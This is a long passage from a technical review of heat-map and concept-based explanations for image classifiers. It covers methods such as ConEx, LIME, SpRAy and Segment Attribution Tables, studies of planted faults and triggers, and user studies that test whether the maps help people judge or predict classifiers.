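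For a photograph that VGG16 classified as an American chameleon, the summary listed five concepts with their shares of the attribution:

- lizards, 40.62%
- elongated shapes with distinct edges, 21.35%
- elongated green leaves or stems, 21.29%
- rough, scaly texture, 8.60%
- circular holes or openings, which matched the lizard's eye, 8.14%

This is more informative than a heat map that only colours the lizard, because it separates texture from shape in the same area and shows that the leaves in the background also contributed.

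The verbal explanations can also go beyond the evidence. One channel that usually responded to parallel wooden sticks, such as matches, influenced the classification of a cheeseburger photograph, where it highlighted the French fries. GPT-4o explained that fries are often served with cheeseburgers. That may be why the channel mattered, but the calculation shows only that it did. GPT-4o is instructed to choose among several kinds of connection, including none, but a language model can find a plausible connection between almost any pattern and any class.

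In the user test, 21 volunteers rated the explanations for eight photographs. They agreed that the concept name fitted the example images in 78% of cases, but that the description identified the highlighted areas in only 61%. They found the explanation of the top concept useful in 92% of cases, compared with 56% to 58% for the other four. They found the final summary helpful in 75% of cases, but only 33% of the answers rated it more helpful than the separate descriptions. The test had no comparison group or prediction task, so these figures measure satisfaction with the explanations, not whether people understood the classifier better.

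Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, begin with the words and then look for them inside the classifier:

1. GPT-4o proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for "hornbill".
2. A segmentation program marks these attributes in photographs of the class. The method keeps those that appear in at least 15% of the photographs and meet a minimum overlap with the object.
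3. The method runs marked segments through the classifier and averages its internal activations, once for segments that show the concept and once for segments that show other concepts. The difference between the averages represents the concept.
4. For a new photograph, the method finds where the activations match this difference and combines the result with an LRP map.
5. It blanks out the matching area and records the fall in the class probability as a share of the original.

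If the probability of "hornbill" fell from 0.8 to 0.2 when the beak disappeared (invented numbers), the weight of "yellow beak" would be 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The final heat map is a weighted sum of the concept maps. So far, the method can draw these maps only for convolutional networks.

ConEx did better than eight heat-map methods in insertion and deletion tests. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its deletion score was 8.49, against 12.74 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). But its vocabulary comes from a language model's idea of what each class looks like, and the overlap rule favours concepts that lie on the object. A copyright tag would be very unlikely to make the list for "horse", so the map could leave it out even if the classifier relied on it. Elisha and colleagues suggest that grounding explanations in concepts like these may reduce the influence of misleading correlations. Doing so may well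 remove the correlations from the explanation, but it doesn't change the classifier.

Naming the concepts doesn't solve the zebra problem either. If the classifier needs both stripes and four legs, blanking out either one removes the whole score, so each concept gets a weight of 1. The two weights add up to twice the score, from which a careful reader could infer that the concepts interact. But the final map adds the concepts into one picture, so a reader can't make that inference from the map.

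Elisha and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Each of 58 participants saw photographs with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five for the same class, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They chose correctly in 72.1% of cases with ConEx, compared with 58.5% for ACE and 34.3% for MCD, two earlier concept methods. People could therefore usually tell what the highlighted concepts were, whereas with many heat maps they have to guess. However, the test included no ordinary heat maps, and participants matched pictures with pictures, which they could do well without knowing how the classifier would respond to a new image, such as one of a striped towel.

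## Using maps to find a classifier that relies on the wrong cue

The best practical argument for heat maps is that they have exposed faults that accuracy scores missed. Test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs, so they contain the same accidental cues. A classifier that recognises horses by a copyright tag gets a good score as long as the test photographs of horses have the tag too. Even an imprecise map can raise suspicion in such a case if it highlights an area that should be irrelevant, such as the tag.

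### Wolves in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

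The researchers then showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right. The other two were a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the questions again.

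Before seeing the maps, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue.

The study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without maps. Some students may have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated questions as a hint that they had missed something. This probably does not explain the whole rise from 12 to 25, but nobody can tell how much of the rise the maps caused. Every student also judged a faulty classifier, so the study does not show whether maps would have lowered trust in a good one. The conditions also made the cue easier to spot, because the two mistakes pointed to the snow and the students already knew that classifiers can learn accidental cues.

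### Sorting maps into groups

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a classifier that relied on a copyright tag to recognise horses, a fault that nobody had planted. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.) About a fifth of the horse photographs in the classifier's image collection had the tag, which had escaped notice because people rarely look through all 9,963 images. Both this classifier and a neural network that recognised horses by the horse and rider did very well on the test photographs.

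Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photographs to check what the maps suggested. When they cut out the tag, the first classifier's score for "horse" dropped significantly, while the network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the first classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the maps, but the researchers got the idea for them from the maps.

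Reading maps one at a time is slow, and it is easy to miss a cue that appears in few of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps for a class into groups:

1. Make an LRP map for each photograph of the class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size so that a program can compare them cell by cell.
3. Group the maps that resemble each other, using a method called spectral clustering.
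4. Use the numbers that this method produces, called eigenvalues, to judge how many distinct groups there are.
5. Look at examples from each group and work out what they have in common.

In one common form of spectral clustering, the eigenvalues come from the table

$$L = D - W$$

where $W$ lists how similar each pair of maps is, and $D$ holds each map's total similarity to the others. Take four invented maps, two of which highlight the bottom-left corner and two the centre. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The large jump after the second one indicates two groups. If all four maps had a similarity of 1, the eigenvalues would be 0, 4, 4 and 4, and the jump after the first would indicate a single group.

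For the classifier that used the tag, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. They highlighted the tag in the remaining two groups, one of upright photographs and the other of wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed that the neural network was treating artificially filled borders as evidence for "aeroplane". The network accepted only square images, so software filled in the borders of photographs with other shapes, and on aeroplane photographs the filling was mostly plain blue. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. This result is more convincing than the wolf study because nobody knew the cue in advance and a separate test confirmed it. However,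 the method's developers reported this success themselves and gave no count of the faults that the method missed.

### Adding up attributions by name

SpRAy compares maps by position, so it can split one cue into several groups, as it did when the tag appeared in both upright and wide photographs. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that a watermark in a different place in each photograph would be harder still to recognise as one cue. Their Segment Attribution Tables sort attributions by the name of the region rather than by position.

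A segmentation program first finds the regions of each photograph that match a list of names, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark". The table then records the average attribution in each region:

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)\,A(x,y)$$

Here $A$ is the heat map, $M_i$ is 1 inside region $i$ and 0 outside it, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the region. Hinns and Martens take the absolute value of each average, rank the regions, and combine the tables for many photographs.

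Averaging attribution over a region's pixels favours small regions, which helps to expose small cues. Suppose a watermark of 500 pixels has a total attribution of 5, and a horse's body of 20,000 pixels has a total of 40. The averages are 0.01 and 0.002, so the watermark ranks first even though the body's total is eight times as large. However, positive and negative attributions within a region can cancel, leaving an average near 0. This could happen to the retinal lesions with positive edges and negative interiors.

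The way the tables are combined also affects how strongly rare cues show up. Suppose a watermark appears in 10 of 100 photographs and has an average attribution of 0.05 across those ten. If the other 90 photographs count as 0, the average falls to 0.005. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that counting the zeros can hide rare cases, so their diagrams also give each region's average over only the photographs in which it appears, and the number of those photographs.

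To test the tables, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras and added watermarks in random corners of some zebra photographs. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence when about 15% of the zebra training photographs had one. Accuracy stayed fairly steady until the share reached 25%, when accuracy on test photographs with and without watermarks differed by 3.6 percentage points. At the highest shares the difference reached 50 points, because the network classified all photographs with a watermark as zebras and all others as horses.

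The tables therefore gave an earlier warning than accuracy, but the experiment's design made this easier. "Watermark" was on the list of 12 names because Hinns and Martens had planted it, and they made the maps from the watermarked test set, so the cue was rare in the training photographs but not in the ones they inspected. Their result shows that the tables can detect a weak reliance on a named cue, but not that they would find a cue present in only a few of the inspected photographs or one missing from the list. Comparing class scores for the same photographs with and without the watermark might also have given an early warning, since a score can shift well before the answer changes.

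Hinns and Martens also tested a less artificial case, a collection of photographs in which each human action has a typical setting, such as rock walls for climbing. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one that had also seen the actions in other settings. The second network gave the person more weight in all three classes examined. But the person ranked first in only one of the six tables for the two networks, so even the second network relied heavily on the surroundings.

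### Faults that researchers planted

Published successes say little about how often maps miss a fault. To find out, researchers plant faults and check whether the maps reveal them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted birds onto pictures of the sky and dogs onto pictures of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images sorted 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them into the matching class, so it had learned to classify by background. They compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background, and most of the methods revealed this fault. Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on SSIM, a measure of image similarity, while random maps scored almost 0. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

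Maps are less useful for finding wrong labels, because a wrong label is not in any part of the photograph that a map could mark. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps of mislabelled images with maps of the same images from a network trained on the right labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of the error.

They also asked 54 people to act as testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's answers and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

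| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who judged the classifier that relied on the background said the map had not highlighted what they expected. Some recommended it anyway, and with integrated gradients the median recommendation was the same as for the sound classifier. People rejected the other faulty classifiers more firmly, including one with random weights in its top layer, but mainly because the answers were wrong. Wrong answers would not help people detect reliance on a cue such as the horse tag, which produces right answers on the test photographs. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might rely more on maps in a field where they can't judge the answers themselves.

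### Cues that the user does not suspect

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examines the harder case, in which the user doesn't know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to estimate age groups from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in knees and identify dog breeds. For the faulty networks, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They called a network faulty only if adding the cue to images from other classes changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. For a sound network, the figure had to be below 10%.

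For the hand X-rays, the table shows how similar each method's maps are to an ideal map that marks only the cue.

| Method | Tag, faulty network | Tag, sound network | Blur, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, and only somewhat less clearly when it did not. For the dog breeds, gradient maps matched the tag slightly better in the sound network (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71). Guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change when the weights are randomised, had the highest scores for the tag in both networks. Anyone who sees colour on a tag should therefore cover the tag and check the classifier's score before concluding that the classifier relies on it.

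The maps did not reveal the blur, even though it covered a definite part of the image. Even a map that coloured the whole background would not have shown that the network relied on the blur. In the experiment with birds and dogs, colour on the background was informative because viewers could tell that the network was using the wrong part of the image without knowing which feature of the sky it relied on.

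A map can reveal that a classifier relies on a tag only if the user makes it from an image that has the tag, and for the class that goes with the tag. A user who already suspects the tag can choose such an image and class, but one who doesn't may inspect only untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty and sound networks' maps of untagged X-rays and concluded that they would not reveal the fault. The maps' similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. A user with one classifier could not see this difference, having no sound copy to compare it with, and two sound networks' maps might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown cues.

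In a second user study, 200 people rated classifiers of dog breeds on the same scale from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible misleading cues. In both groups, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 4 when people saw no explanation and 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people a little more cautious. The median fell to 2 only among people who had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses to test. A warning might help more if people can choose the images and cover the suspected cue.

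### Stickers and an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a network, each of which made it give a particular wrong answer. When a smiley-face sticker was added to photographs, the network classified 95.8% of them as bullfrogs, whatever they showed. A green star made it classify wallets as orangutans. Some triggers changed the style of the whole picture, and others were ordinary objects, such as a fork.

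The heat-map tests covered only the stickers, which have a known location. They measured how well maps from 16 methods correlated with the sticker's true location in 100 photographs, using two networks. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, which does not use the network. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods beat the edge detector on average, but only modestly.

This is a poor result, given that every photograph contained the trigger. But a map can score low on this measure and still show a person where the trigger is. Each sticker filled about 8% of the photograph. A map that marked exactly a quarter of the sticker, and nothing else, would have a correlation of only 0.48, although a viewer would immediately look at the sticker. However, Casper and colleagues note that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association, so real faults may be harder to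 find.

Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that generate pictures designed to make the classifier give a particular answer. These methods don't need photographs of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Even with the best methods, people chose correctly less than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and no method worked for the style triggers. Casper and colleagues conclude that these methods achieve more than heat maps while using less information. That is plausible, but a correlation and a multiple-choice score are not directly comparable.

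### Photographs that nobody has

Casper and colleagues' main argument against heat maps, which does not depend on these scores, is that a map describes how the classifier handled a photograph the user already has. If none of the photographs contains a green star, no map can show what a star would do. If one of them does, the user can see that the network has called a wallet an orangutan, so looking at the answers may be as useful as looking at maps. The user also cannot safely infer the effect of a star from the maps of other photographs, because Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem showed that predicting the effect of even a small change from attributions can be no better than guessing.

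The argument holds for unfamiliar images, but maps of familiar ones are more useful than it implies. The horse tag and the blue borders led to right answers, so someone checking only the answers would have seen correctly labelled horses and aeroplanes, with no reason to suspect the tag rather than the grass, the fence or the rider. Sorting the maps reduced a whole class of photographs to four patterns, two of them plainly wrong, which narrowed the search to something a person could test.

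Once the maps had highlighted the copyright tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues could make an image of a Ferrari with the tag, so the collection didn't need to contain one. The cue still has to appear in some of the original photographs, and someone has to recognise it as wrong. The approach also assumes that the classifier's developer is honest, because people can make a model produce misleading maps.

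## Measuring whether people perform better with the map

The wolf study had no control group. To measure the effect of the maps, researchers have to give them to some people and not others, then compare how often each group is right.

### Three groups and two counts

A good test of whether heat maps help people judge if a classifier's answer is right assigns participants at random to at least three groups, which all see the same images and answers. One group gets no map, another gets the real heat maps, and a third gets sham maps, which look like heat maps but do not depend on the classifier. For example, the sham maps can come from a program that marks whatever stands out in a photograph. This third group is needed because any coloured picture may make people look longer or concentrate on the main object. If sham maps help as much as real ones, the benefit doesn't come from what the maps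 show about the classifier.

Researchers also need separate counts for the classifier's right and wrong answers. In this invented example, a classifier sorts 100 images into two classes and gets 80 right. Anyone who rejects its answer chooses the other class.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 14 |
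| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 82 |

Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, rises from 80% without maps to 82% with them. People with maps therefore do better than the classifier alone, which is also right 80% of the time. They wrongly reject six fewer of its right answers, but they accept 14 of its errors instead of 10. The maps do more harm than good if accepting an error is more than 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

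The result also depends on how often the classifier is right. If $p$ is the share of its answers that are right, and people accept a share $a_r$ of the right answers and $a_w$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{team accuracy} = p\,a_r + (1-p)(1-a_w)$$

In the example, maps raise $a_r$ from 0.875 to 0.95 and $a_w$ from 0.5 to 0.7. This adds $0.075p$ to team accuracy and subtracts $0.2(1-p)$, so the gain and loss are equal when $p$ is about 0.73. If the classifier were right half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower team accuracy from about 69% to 62.5%.

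Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the general readiness to accept. It measures the ability by

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(a_r) - \Phi^{-1}(a_w)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts shares into standard deviations. In the example, $d'$ is 1.15 without maps and 1.12 with them. The maps have not made people any better at spotting errors. They have only made people readier to accept, which pays off because most of the answers are right.

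### What 68 studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications, all of which measured what people did with heat maps rather than what they thought of the maps. Of these studies, 47 compared performance with and without maps. Müller's percentages correspond to 33 studies in which the maps had no effect on performance, 26 in which they improved it and 14 in which they made it worse. The counts add up to more than 47 because one study can have several results, such as a benefit for some images and no effect for others.

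The counts don't show how large or consistent the effects were, and Müller warns against drawing strong conclusions from them. The review also set no minimum quality standard for the studies it included, and only about half of them reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. But null effects were so common that we shouldn't assume a map will help.

In 37 of the 68 studies, people had to judge the classifier, for example by predicting its answer. In 27 they had to judge the image, for example by naming the object in it, and in four they did both. Results varied a lot within each group, so Müller also sorted the studies by what people needed to work out:

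| What people had to do | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Find a bias or bug in the classifier | The most consistent benefits, across eight publications |
| Learn how the classifier tells two similar kinds of leaf apart | Benefits in both studies |
| Understand why it confuses two similar classes | No benefits in any of three publications |
| Predict whether it is right | Benefits in two studies, none in two others, and benefits only for wrong answers in a fifth |
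| Classify everyday objects | No benefits except in comparison with chance |
| Classify difficult images, such as similar birds or medical scans | Usually no benefits except in comparison with chance |
| Learn to recognise new categories, with maps as feedback during training | Benefits in both publications |

Müller attributes these differences to how well each task matches what a map can show. A map shows where the evidence is, so it helps when knowing the location is enough. Colour on the snow is nearly enough to show that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, but colour on the face explains very little when a classifier confuses two kinds of fox with similar faces. Maps also did not help people guess someone's exact age, probably because people already knew where to look for wrinkles but not how to convert them into years.

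The same account fits a study of experienced chess players. One kind of map helped them choose moves, while two others made them play worse because the maps highlighted too few or too many positions. Earlier research on visual inspection, where people search for small targets such as a weapon in luggage, also found that correct highlights help and misplaced ones do harm. Müller could not check whether heat maps have this benefit, because the relevant studies compared people who had both the map and the classifier's answer with people who had neither.

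The choice of heat-map method and the quality of the map both mattered less than Müller expected. Even badly distorted maps usually did not reduce performance, which makes sense if people could not use the location a map highlighted in the first place.

Maps helped people judge the classifier mostly when its answer was wrong, but helped them judge the image only when its answer was right. Müller finds this plausible because a map can show someone checking a classifier that it used the wrong area, and can direct someone studying an image to the right one.

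The division is not always clear. Deciding whether a classifier's answer is correct involves both the classifier and the image, and Müller splits studies of this task between the two groups. Of the five publications cited for benefits in image tasks when answers were right, two asked people to predict the classifier's answers, which the review otherwise treats as judging the classifier. The distinction is useful for planning a test, but not for predicting its result.

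### Predicting the classifier after the maps have gone

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues had participants study five images with the classifier's answers, then predict its answers for seven new images. Participants did this three times. While studying, one group saw real maps, one saw sham maps and one saw none. Nobody saw a map while predicting. This precaution matters because a method could hide the classifier's answer in the map, and people could then score perfectly without having learned anything about how the classifier works.

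The researchers recruited 1,150 people online, and the main results come from the 723 who passed the screening, about 30 in each group for each task. One task again used wolves and huskies, with a network that relied on the background. Another used two families of leaves that people could not tell apart by shape. The last used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused. For the wolves and foxes, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so someone who named the animal correctly every time would do no better than chance at predicting them.

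These are the average shares of correct predictions over the three rounds:

| Maps seen while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Sham | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

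For wolves and huskies, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. For leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no map. No method helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM may have come first with wolves and huskies because a coarse blob is enough to point out snow, and the plain gradient may have done well with leaves because their veins and edges need finer detail.

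The sham maps rule out the possibility that any coloured picture would have helped as much in the wolf task. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. That goes beyond their results, because in the leaf task people with sham maps did slightly better than people without maps.

The researchers then looked into why maps had failed with the foxes. Neither the methods' scores on the deletion test nor the complexity of the maps explained it. For wolves and leaves, some of the least useful methods even had the best deletion scores, so a good score on that test is no substitute for trying the maps on people.

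The maps tended to be more useful when the highlighted areas looked more different between the two classes. In the fox photographs, these areas looked very similar. Colour on an ear is little help to someone who needs to know which detail of the ear separates the two foxes. This supports Müller's explanation, but with only three tasks, it is hard to rule out other differences between the fox task and the others.

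### Accepting right and wrong answers

Colin and colleagues' test required people to understand the classifier. In everyday use, people are more likely to be deciding whether to believe an answer it has given. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 studies with 50 participants each. It compared Grad-CAM with three kinds of classifier with built-in explanations. One of these, BagNet, adds up evidence from small regions of the image and also produces heat maps.

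In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a map for the classifier's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants could not use their own knowledge. With Grad-CAM, participants believed 72.4% of the right answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For photographs of ordinary objects from ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

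In another task, participants saw maps for four classes and chose the class they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM on the bird images, they chose correctly in 71.2% of cases when the classifier was right, but in only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The maps therefore gave them almost no help in correcting the classifier's errors.

Kim and colleagues describe the high acceptance of wrong answers as confirmation bias, a tendency to see evidence as support for what one already believes. But they had no group without maps, because people who saw neither names nor maps would have had no basis for judging the answers. The results show that participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones by the maps. They don't show that the maps made participants more trusting, since people might have accepted most answers anyway.

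*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the questions in *HIVE*, arguing that people differ too much in how they put numbers on vague ideas. This criticism mainly concerns classifiers that compare parts of an image with stored examples. It applies less to the task with four maps, where people only had to pick one.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included a group without maps. Each of the 320 participants judged whether 30 answers from a ResNet-34 were right, seeing the photograph and the model's confidence each time. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbation (a method that searches for the small area that best supports the answer) or a sham map from a program that finds the most prominent object. Another group saw the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class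 instead of a map.

The test set contained equal numbers of photographs that the network had classified correctly, ordinary photographs it had got wrong, and photographs altered very slightly to fool it. These are the average scores:

| Shown with the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
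| Sham map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did not do significantly better with either kind of real map than with the sham map. On dog breeds, people with extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than people without maps. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that most participants knew too little about breeds to spot a mistake, and that a map covering much of the dog's body gave them no particular feature to check. On the dog photographs altered to fool the network, a map or a set of similar photographs tended to make people agree with the network's wrong answer.

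The researchers also left out the altered photographs and weighted the results to match the usual mix of easy and difficult images. On ImageNet, people without maps scored 84.8% and the best map group scored 88.8%. A simple rule that accepted every answer above a set confidence level scored 80.8%.

The usual mix contains far more right answers than the test set, in which two thirds were wrong. People with real maps tended to accept more answers, which does little harm when most answers are right. This may partly explain why the maps seemed useful in one calculation and almost useless in the other. It can't fully explain the difference, because people with sham maps tended to reject more answers and still beat the simple rule by about six points or more. Sham maps, which had nothing to do with the classifier, therefore provided at least half of the real maps' extra benefit over showing the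 confidence alone.

Expertise did not obviously change the result. On ImageNet, five machine learning researchers who saw Grad-CAM heat maps scored 68.0%, and six who saw similar photographs scored 76.7%. These groups were very small, and no group of experts worked without either aid.

### Deliberately faulty maps

If maps work by showing people what a model relies on, a map that highlights the wall behind someone's head should make people doubt the model's guess about that person's age. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* with 1,058 participants, about 83 in each group. The model estimated age as a number instead of choosing from a set of classes, but it was a neural network much like an image classifier.

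Everyone who saw a guess saw one from the same accurate model, and only the maps differed. Some people got the model's own map, made with integrated gradients, which mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face. Others got a map from a second model, trained on photographs whose backgrounds were brighter or darker depending on the person's age. That map often marked the background as well as the face. A third set of maps was random and coloured an area near the edge of the picture.

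| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess, no map | 8.4 |
| Guess and the model's own map | 8.0 |
| Guess and the map from the second model | 8.5 |
| Guess and a random map | 8.7 |
| Guess from "Pat", a friendly cartoon robot | 8.0 |

Seeing the model's guess at a person's age helped participants make their own, but adding a heat map made no significant difference, whether the map was good or faulty. Participants did just as well when the model was given a name and a face. Their guesses also stayed about as close to the model's when the map was faulty as when it was good. Some participants noticed that the colours were in strange places but used the model's ages anyway because they looked about right.

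The averages are in the order one would expect if good maps helped a little and bad ones hurt a little. But Chu and colleagues planned the trial to detect differences of one year, and the gap between the model's own map and no map was only 0.4 years, so they can rule out a large benefit more confidently than a small one. It is more worrying that participants didn't react to the faulty maps, because people can only use a map to spot a model that relies on the background if they treat colour on the background as a reason for doubt.

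### When maps make people expect errors

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), maps did create doubt. The 631 participants predicted which of two classes a ResNet-50 had chosen for each photograph, and never learned whether their predictions were right. The classifier was wrong in two thirds of the cases. Some people saw maps equivalent to those from RISE, which covers random parts of the image. Some saw example photographs of both classes, chosen in part by Bayesian teaching, which uses a model of the learner to select the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right conclusion.

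When shown no explanation, people assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. They predicted its answer correctly in 85.3% of cases when it was right, but in only 32.5% when it was wrong. Belief projection was strongest for classes that people knew well, because they expected the classifier to do well on pictures they found easy.

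Maps weakened this assumption. They raised the odds that people predicted correctly by about 54% when the classifier was wrong and lowered them by about 43% when it was right. For example, the classifier answered "flagpole" for a photograph of a barn, and the map showed that the weathervane on top had counted for more than the building. Someone who noticed this had a reason to expect a mistake, but people also expected mistakes when the classifier was right.

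The researchers give percentages for people who saw maps together with well-chosen examples:

| | No explanation | Maps and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All cases in the study | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The overall improvement depends on the classifier being wrong so often. If people kept the same rates with a classifier that was right 80% of the time, their score would fall from 74.7% to 71.9%. The explanations would help only if the classifier were right less than about 64% of the time. In the invented example at the start of this section, maps made people more willing to accept the classifier's answers and helped only when it was right more than 73% of the time. A published gain or loss is therefore of little use for judging another classifier unless the researchers report both rates, so that readers can recalculate the total.

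Yang and colleagues had no group with sham maps, so it is unclear how much of the doubt came from what the maps highlighted. Their results are compatible with those of Nguyen and colleagues, whose participants accepted more answers when they saw maps. A strange map is a clue to an error when people have to predict a classifier's answer, but a map that falls on the dog can look like confirmation when they have to judge an answer about a breed they don't know. Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants to predict a classifier's answers, and the maps again seem to have helped mainly when the classifier was wrong.

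### Physicians

Physicians might use maps better than the public because they know which parts of an image should matter. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) express the common hope that explanations will let physicians compare a prediction with established knowledge and notice when a model relies on an artefact. They review work from 2023 to 2025 and still treat the effect on diagnosis as a question to investigate.

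Six of the 68 studies in Müller's review used medical images, and in these, maps usually did not improve diagnoses compared with the same AI help without maps. In one of them, Jungmann and colleagues (2023) found that maps alone did not make diagnoses more accurate, but maps shown with the model's predictions and confidence did. The maps' contribution is unclear, because the predictions may account for all of the improvement.

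According to Müller, Sayres and colleagues (2019) found that heat maps improved physicians' accuracy only when the disease was present. The maps also led some physicians to diagnose the disease in normal images. They may have mistaken colour on healthy parts of the scan for signs of disease.

How physicians respond may also depend on their experience and on how the map looks. Famiglini and colleagues (2024) showed radiologists images of possible bone fractures. The more experienced radiologists did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Colour mattered more than detail for the less experienced. They did better with an ordinary heat map than with one that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present.

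The pattern that Sayres and colleagues found would matter most in screening, where few people have the disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maps raise the share of diseased scans that physicians diagnose from 80% to 88%, but lower the share of healthy scans they correctly clear from 90% to 88%. In a study with 100 scans of each kind, correct decisions would rise from 170 to 176. Among 1,000 people of whom 50 have the disease, physicians with maps would find four more cases but raise 19 more false alarms, and correct decisions would fall from 895 to 880. Whether four earlier diagnoses justify 19 unnecessary follow-ups depends on the disease and the follow-up, and a hospital can judge this only if the study counts missed cases and false alarms separately.

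## Why people rate heat maps as explanatory

People often say that a heat map explains a classifier's decision, even when the map does not help them predict the classifier's answers or notice its errors. Researchers have tested some possible reasons for this on heat maps, while others come from studies of other kinds of explanation. This section starts with the questions people were asked, because the meaning of a rating depends on them.

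### What people rate

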